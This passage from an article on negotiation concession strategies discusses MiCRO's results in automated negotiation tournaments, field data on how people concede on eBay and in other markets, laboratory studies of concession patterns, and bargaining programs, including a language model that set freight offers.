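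MiCRO was hard to exploit but still finished in the middle. It earned more on average than its opponent in all 18 pairings, though its lead over PinarAgent was too small to be meaningful. Even ChargingBoul got only 0.764 against MiCRO, which got 0.822. But the ranking used average scores, so beating an opponent earned no extra credit, and both programs got 0 when talks failed. MiCRO reached a deal in 71 percent of its negotiations, compared with 89 percent for ChargingBoul.

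The table compares the two programs against the five opponents that least often reached agreements, leaving out MiCRO itself.

| Opponent | Its rate of agreement | MiCRO's score | ChargingBoul's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAgent | 57% | 0.206 | 0.427 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 66% | 0.104 | 0.490 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 68% | 0.383 | 0.560 |
| BIUagent | 68% | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| PinarAgent | 72% | 0.497 | 0.725 |

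These five opponents account for nearly three quarters of the gap between MiCRO's average and ChargingBoul's. MiCRO did better than ChargingBoul against some very accommodating programs, scoring 0.935 against CompromisingAgent, for example, compared with ChargingBoul's 0.798. Renting suggests that MiCRO fails to exploit weaker opponents, fails to reach agreements with them, or both. Judging by the scores, failed agreements seem to have mattered more, although ChargingBoul clearly exploited ThirdAgent better.

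Learning helped many of the other programs. The top four in Renting's rerun all learned between negotiations, and DreamTeam109Agent rose from 17th place to 3rd when it could use what it had stored. MiCRO does not learn, but it also did better when its opponents could, dropping from 10th place to 14th when Renting erased every program's files after each negotiation. A program like this can benefit if its opponents become better at reaching agreements with it. An opponent that has met MiCRO before may have learned that it must keep making new offers to get anything in return, which is what a tit-for-tat strategy is supposed to teach.

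MiCRO took part again in 2023 and came second of 15, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*.

### Negotiations among three parties

The same paper tested the version of MiCRO for several parties, which concedes only as often as its least willing opponent. The other three programs were the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, which all involved three parties. The four programs negotiated in every possible group of three, including groups with several copies of one program, on ten problems from the 2015 competition.

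| Program | Average utility | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 0.758 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough to be due to chance. There were two equilibria in which each company picked a single program. Three copies of MiCRO earned 0.837 each, and three copies of PonPoko earned 0.746 each.

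MiCRO did much worse with a tough third party, because it follows its least willing opponent. In a group of two MiCROs and one PonPoko, each MiCRO scored 0.631 and PonPoko scored 0.615. A company that had to join one MiCRO and one PonPoko would have done better with any of the other three programs, and best with AgreeableAgent2018, which scored 0.701.

### Whether the problems are too easy

De Jonge attributes MiCRO's success to a symmetry in the usual test problems. In 29 of the 35 problems from 2012 and 2013, two MiCRO players settle within 0.1 of the Nash solution for both sides, close to the deal a player with a good opponent model would seek. The tournaments may therefore have understated the value of opponent modelling, which de Jonge still considers essential to automated negotiation.

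Renting's results only partly support the idea that this symmetry explains MiCRO's scores. The computer-generated problems of 2022 were less symmetrical than the older hand-designed ones, though about a third were still perfectly balanced by Renting's measure, which compares MiCRO's deal with the one that has the largest total utility. When Renting scored balanced and unbalanced problems separately, all the programs did better on the balanced ones, but the ranking hardly changed.

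De Jonge recommends testing new strategies on harder problems, such as the board game Diplomacy or the very large problems from 2014, where the value of one issue can depend on what the parties decide about another.

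## Do people and language models concede this way when no rule obliges them?

Most people who haggle keep to the monotonic rule although nothing forces them to, whereas tournament programs concede the way their designers wrote them to. The best evidence on how common this is among people comes from records of real bargaining. Those records don't include the least the seller would have taken or the most the buyer would have paid, so researchers can't use them to work out how much a concession cost the person who made it. In a laboratory, researchers can set both limits and have a program play one side, which lets them measure the effect of a single pattern of concessions. But laboratory stakes are usually low, and participants may rarely meet the programmed patterns anywhere else.

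### How often people take back an offer

The largest set of records comes from eBay's Best Offer feature. A seller posts an asking price, and a buyer can pay it or offer less. The other side then has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter, and each side may make up to three offers after the asking price. The two sides alternate offers, and neither has to concede. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) and made much of the data public.

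Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, compared the eBay records with six other kinds of negotiation. Before their analysis, they discarded every negotiation in which a buyer lowered a bid or a seller raised a price. The table shows their counts of discarded negotiations as percentages. It covers negotiations with at least three offers and excludes some with other irregularities, such as a seller asking less than the buyer had bid.

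| Negotiations over | Number | Share with a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Auto rickshaw fares in Jaipur, India | 2,058 | 0% |
| Goods on eBay | 7,029,110 | 0.7% |
| Used cars, between US businesses | 21,955 | 1.0% |
| Import tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,732 | 1.5% |
| Injury claims against a US insurer | 80,576 | 7.7% |
| Houses in Colorado | 198 | 11.1% |
| Answers to quiz questions on a Spanish TV show | 258 | 20.9% |

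These figures are rough. The rickshaw passengers worked for the researchers and wrote down the offers after each negotiation, so they may have forgotten a retreat. The insurance records often list several offers from one day without their times, so Keniston and colleagues arranged the insurer's offers for each day in rising order and the claimant's demands in falling order, which hides any retreat within the day. They suggest that the higher percentages reflect recording errors or new information that reached a party during the talks. For example, an accident victim who learns that an injury is permanent has good reason to ask for more.

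Retreats are also rare on eBay because the negotiations are short. The average negotiation in the sample has 3.4 offers, counting the asking price, and the third offer is the first that could be a retreat. The quiz negotiations averaged 5.5 offers within a three-minute limit.

Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, apply a slightly wider test to the eBay data, under which every offer must lie between the previous two. About 1.17 percent of negotiations fail it. Some of these failures may not be retreats. For example, if a seller asks 100 dollars, is offered 80 and then asks 120, the two may have agreed by message to trade two copies.

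### Standing still

Sellers on eBay seldom repeat a price either. They repeated the asking price in 1.3 percent of the 6.7 million negotiations in which they answered the buyer's first bid with a price, and repeated a price at some stage in 5.3 percent. These figures understate how often sellers refuse to concede, because Send and Serena left out negotiations in which the seller declined a bid without naming a price and the buyer then bid again. These and similar cases made up about 15 percent of the original data.

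When the seller repeated the asking price, 9.6 percent of negotiations ended in a sale, compared with 32.3 percent of the others. Sellers who repeat a price may differ from the rest in other ways, so Send and Serena also compared them only with sellers who had closed at most a fifth of the gap between the two offers. Sellers who repeated their price were still less likely to sell, and those who did sell did not get a significantly better price.

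A tit-for-tat seller would concede least to the buyers who offer least. Sellers on eBay were more likely to repeat their price after a very low bid, but also after a bid close to the asking price. By Send and Serena's estimates, a repeat was least likely when the bid was about 47 percent of the asking price. They think a low bid offends or provokes the seller, while a high one reveals that the buyer might pay the full price. They cite a laboratory study by Engler and Page in which many people answered an opening proposal with a counter-offer so low that they expected the other side to refuse it.

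The best predictor of whether a seller would repeat their price was whether they had done so with earlier buyers. This fits the assumption in Abreu and Gul's model that some bargainers are simply stubborn. Their account of rational bargainers imitating stubborn ones fits less well, because sellers with little Best Offer experience repeated their price more than twice as often as the others (1.88 against 0.75 percent). Experienced sellers tended to make concessions of intermediate size.

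The eBay records don't include the parties' private limits, so they can't show directly how many failed negotiations could have succeeded. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen work out ranges for those limits using weak assumptions, such as that nobody accepts a deal at a loss. They estimate that for the median product, 43 percent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

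### Do people return concessions?

On eBay, a larger concession by one side tends to be followed by a larger one from the other. Backus and Tadelis (2020) call this "reciprocal gradualism" in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* and write that bargaining theory has great difficulty explaining it.

The measure behind this finding differs from those that tit-for-tat programs use. It is the share of the remaining gap that a new offer closes:

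γ = (new offer − own last offer) / (other side's last offer − own last offer)

A seller who asks for $200, is offered $160 and lowers the price to $180 has a γ of 0.5. Staying at $200 would give a γ of 0, and dropping to $160 would give 1.

A bargainer can raise this share, γ, while giving up less money. Suppose a seller asks 100 euros and a buyer has bid 60. If the seller comes down by 10, the gap is 30, and a buyer who closes a quarter of it adds 7.50. If the seller comes down by 30, the gap is 10, and a buyer who closes half of it adds 5. The eBay pattern is therefore compatible with tit-for-tat in euros but does not establish it.

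Keniston and colleagues report the average share at each stage, which gives a rough idea of how much people return. The table applies the eBay averages to a negotiation that opens with an asking price of 100 dollars and a first bid of 60 dollars, which is close to the usual ratio.

| Move | Share of the gap closed | New price | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 42% | 83.20 | 16.80 |
| Buyer | 38% | 68.82 | 8.82 |
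| Seller | 23% | 79.89 | 3.31 |
| Buyer | 31% | 72.25 | 3.43 |
| Seller | 19% | 78.44 | 1.45 |

In three of the four replies, the concession is about half the one before it or less. Perhaps nobody bargained exactly this way, because the later averages include only the negotiations that lasted that long.

Concessions in the used-car trade are more one-sided. The opening offer is the highest bid from an auction that failed to reach the seller's secret minimum. This bid averages 7,444 dollars, and sellers' first asking price averages 8,918. From the third offer to the eighth, buyers close an average of 33 to 39 percent of the remaining gap on each turn, while sellers close only 12 to 18 percent. At the top of these ranges, a buyer facing the average opening gap would add 575 dollars, and the seller would then take off about 160.

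None of this proves that one concession causes the next. Two people who both want a quick sale will both make large concessions, even if neither pays attention to the other. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to control one side's concessions.

In an early experiment, boys at a summer camp bargained as buyers against sellers who followed a prearranged program. The boys became tougher when the seller became softer as the talks went on, and kept their rate of concession the same when the seller did. This is nearly the opposite of the eBay pattern, but the two can be reconciled. A seller whose price falls on schedule, as in time-dependent programs, gives the buyer a reason to wait, whereas a tit-for-tat seller stops conceding when the buyer does.

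People's responses to a concession may also depend on its circumstances. In *Concession-Making and Conflict Resolution* (Komorita, 1973), male undergraduates played a prisoner's dilemma against a program, believing they were playing each other. The experiment varied how long the deadlock lasted before the program made a conciliatory move, and how much the program gave up by making it.

In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) discuss earlier tests of how a bargainer's way of conceding affects the chance that a negotiation fails, including one that Esser and Komorita published in 1975. They describe the findings as mixed and the samples as too small to detect many effects.

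A programmed opponent can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer told their subjects that some opponents were computers that would insist on a fixed demand. When they introduced a computer that demanded 20, many more human subjects demanded 20 themselves.

People bargaining in the laboratory match each other's tactics. In *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes*, pairs negotiated over several issues and could gain by giving way on one in return for another. They answered hard bargaining with hard bargaining and cooperative moves with cooperative moves. However, only about 40 percent of their offers were systematic concessions, so people negotiating over several issues often do something other than lower their last demand.

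One experiment casts doubt on how much the exchange of concessions matters. Two people had up to a fixed number of attempts to agree on dividing a known sum, with unequal payoffs if they failed. Between attempts, some pairs saw each other's earlier offers, some learned only that they had not yet agreed, and some got no information. People can't return concessions they don't see, but the three groups failed to agree equally often, and their divisions of the money were similarly even. In such a simple game, both players may arrive at a sensible division on their own. Pairs that were allowed more attempts failed more often, because they conceded less.

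### Splitting the difference

The most common concession, apart from none at all, is exactly half of the gap. Keniston and colleagues found a cluster of such offers in all seven settings. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more likely the other side was to accept an offer that split the difference than its generosity alone would predict.

| Negotiations over | Offers that split the difference | All offers accepted | Extra acceptance for a split |
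|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw fares | 19% | 20% | 5.7 (not significant) |
| Used cars | 18% | 38% | 12.0 |
| Tariffs | 17% | 7% | 6.8 |
| TV quiz answers | 14% | 26% | 15.1 |
| eBay goods | 12% | 20% | 8.5 |
| Houses | 8% | 73% | 15.8 (not significant) |
| Injury claims | 4% | 34% | 21.9 |

The tariff figures need careful interpretation because few countries exchanged many offers. Keniston and colleagues therefore treated a zero tariff and the existing tariff as the first two offers, so a country that asked for a tariff to be halved counts as having split the difference.

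On eBay, an offer that moves 55 percent of the way towards the other side's is less likely to be accepted than one that splits the difference evenly. Keniston and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which a bargainer who departs from the custom of even splits looks weak, so the other side holds out for more. But infinitely many other equilibria exist, so this one can't explain why the custom is so widespread.

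They prefer an explanation based on fairness. Suppose a seller asks for 100 dollars and the buyer refuses and offers 50. A rational buyer who values the item at less than 100 would always refuse, while one who values it at more might have accepted. From the refusal alone, the seller can therefore take 100 as the buyer's highest possible value. If the seller refuses 50, the buyer can likewise take 50 as the seller's lowest possible value. The two can then treat the range from 50 to 100 as the gain to be shared and 75 as a fair price, although their real limits may be different. The argument assumes that people draw conclusions from refusals but not from the size of a counter-offer.

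If both sides keep splitting the difference, they are playing a weakened form of tit-for-tat. From openings of 100 and 60 euros, the seller comes down by 20 to 80, the buyer goes up by 10 to 70, the seller comes down by 5 to 75, and so on. Every concession is half the size of the previous one. With opening offers *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the price approaches

⅓ · *x*<sub>1</sub> + ⅔ · *x*<sub>2</sub>

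which is about 73 euros here. An exact copier of amounts would have settled at 80. The second offer counts twice as much as the first, because the person who made the first offer is also the first to split.

In practice the other side often accepts the first offer to split the difference, so the price ends up halfway between the opening offers, as it does when each side exactly copies the other's concessions. Backus and Tadelis note that a party who expects this should open with an extreme demand. But Keniston and colleagues report that sellers are less likely to split the difference after an extremely low bid, and Send and Serena found that sellers were more likely to refuse any concession in response to such bids.

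A split by one side also made a split in reply more likely, by 12.5 percentage points on eBay and 14.4 points in injury claims. Among the used-car dealers, it made almost no difference.

### What the size of the steps gives away

*The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies, with 2,311 participants, of concessions that shrink from round to round, using price series such as 1,500, 1,210, 1,180 and 1,170 dollars. Compared with people who received other patterns, those who received shrinking concessions thought the other side was closer to its limit, made less ambitious counter-offers and ended with worse deals.

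INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds* gives the average counter-offers that buyers made to a seller called Alex.

| Alex's concessions | Buyers' average counter-offer |
|---|---|
| Shrank at a moderate pace | 975 dollars |
| Shrank slowly | 957 dollars |
| One huge step, then tiny ones | 937 dollars |
| Stayed the same size | 909 dollars |

A slow decline is hard for the buyer to notice. A huge first step makes the opening price look like a bluff, and the tiny steps after it look manipulative. The effect was larger when the concessions stretched over more rounds. Thinking of a target price before talks protected recipients.

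A seller can make smaller and smaller concessions long before reaching its real limit, so shrinking steps can be a false signal. Some programs shrink their steps automatically. In Lee and Chang's example, a seller that copied the buyer's percentage concessions cut its price by about 26, 22, 19, 16, 14 and 12 dollars while the buyer raised its bid by 10 dollars each time. The seller's steps shrank only because each 10 dollars was a smaller percentage of a rising bid. A person bargaining with this program might conclude that it had little left to give.

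Time-dependent programs that hold firm until late send the opposite signal. With a limit of 40, an opening demand of 100 and *e* at 0.2, Ann's program concedes about 2 points in the first half of the talks, 12 in the third quarter and 46 in the last quarter. A person who saw the concessions growing would have good reason to wait for more.

Tey and colleagues found that most negotiators do not naturally make each concession smaller than the last. But in the reconstruction from eBay averages, the seller's three concessions were 16.80, 3.31 and 1.45 dollars, close to the pattern of one huge step followed by tiny ones. These averages may misrepresent individual sellers, because those who made a large first concession often sold at once and do not appear in the later rounds.

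The timing of a concession affects how people judge a deal as well as its price. *Unilateral concessions from the other party* (Kwon and Weingart, 2004) compared concessions made immediately, gradually or after a delay, first in written scenarios and then in role-played negotiations. It also varied whether the concession was attributed to the negotiator's skill or to outside constraints. In the scenarios, the timing changed how much people thought the object was worth and how satisfied they were with the other party. A seller who drops the price at the first request may save time but make the buyer suspect that something is wrong with the goods.

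### When people have to concede

Economists have also tested a rule close to the standstill rule in the laboratory. One person proposed how to divide a sum of money, and the other set the smallest share they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, they could try again, up to three or five times. In one version, they could try again only if at least one of them had conceded.

Under the rule, proposers opened with lower offers and responders with higher demands than they did without it, and both then conceded more. People who may have to make concessions later have a reason to leave themselves room to do so. The larger concessions under a monotonic concession protocol may therefore come partly from exaggerated openings.

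Proposers also got significantly less when concessions were compulsory than when they were voluntary. In theory, a proposer should get nearly everything in either version, because a responder should accept any positive amount at the last attempt, but real proposers got less than that in both. A longer series of attempts did not make agreement more likely.

### Programs that bargain with people or learn from them

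A program that negotiates with people can't count on exchanging thousands of offers, as tournament programs do. Negotiation experts told Jonker and Aydoğan (2021) that talks typically last about three rounds in the United States and about twenty in North Africa. Their program, Deniz, plans its concessions over the number of rounds it expects and borrows from tit-for-tat to avoid exploitation. If the other side makes a cooperative move and then retreats, Deniz repeats its offer. After a second retreat in a row it concedes once more, and after further retreats it makes no concession.

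Deniz negotiated job contracts with people, over issues such as salary, working hours and a company car, and earned significantly more than they did. Much of that advantage may come from its planned concession curve. Deniz classes a repeated offer as cooperative, so it keeps conceding to an opponent who doesn't move. Its protection works against people who retreat to less generous offers, but the eBay evidence suggests that few people do this.

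Programs that learn from human bargaining may not adopt its customs. Send and Serena report that Green and Plunkett (2021) used the eBay records to train bargaining programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and keeps those that earn most. The trained sellers sold more items at higher prices than human sellers did. They responded especially harshly to generous first bids, which they treated as evidence that the buyer would pay more, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have made a concession in return. A nearly optimal strategy for a buyer was to offer two thirds of the asking price and then accept any counteroffer.

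In a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model that set a freight broker's offers retreated from an earlier offer more than twice in the average negotiation, while fewer than one in a hundred negotiations between people on eBay contained any retreat. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the freight negotiations could last longer. Some of the model's retreats may also have been sensible if the broker's target price moved during these negotiations, as it did in the study's main test.

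The figure describes what one fairly small model did by default in one trade. It does not show whether the model could have kept to the rule if told to. Because it only counts retreats, it also does not show whether the model reciprocated the carriers' concessions. Testing that would require varying the size of the other side's concessions while keeping everything else the same, as Tey and colleagues did with people.
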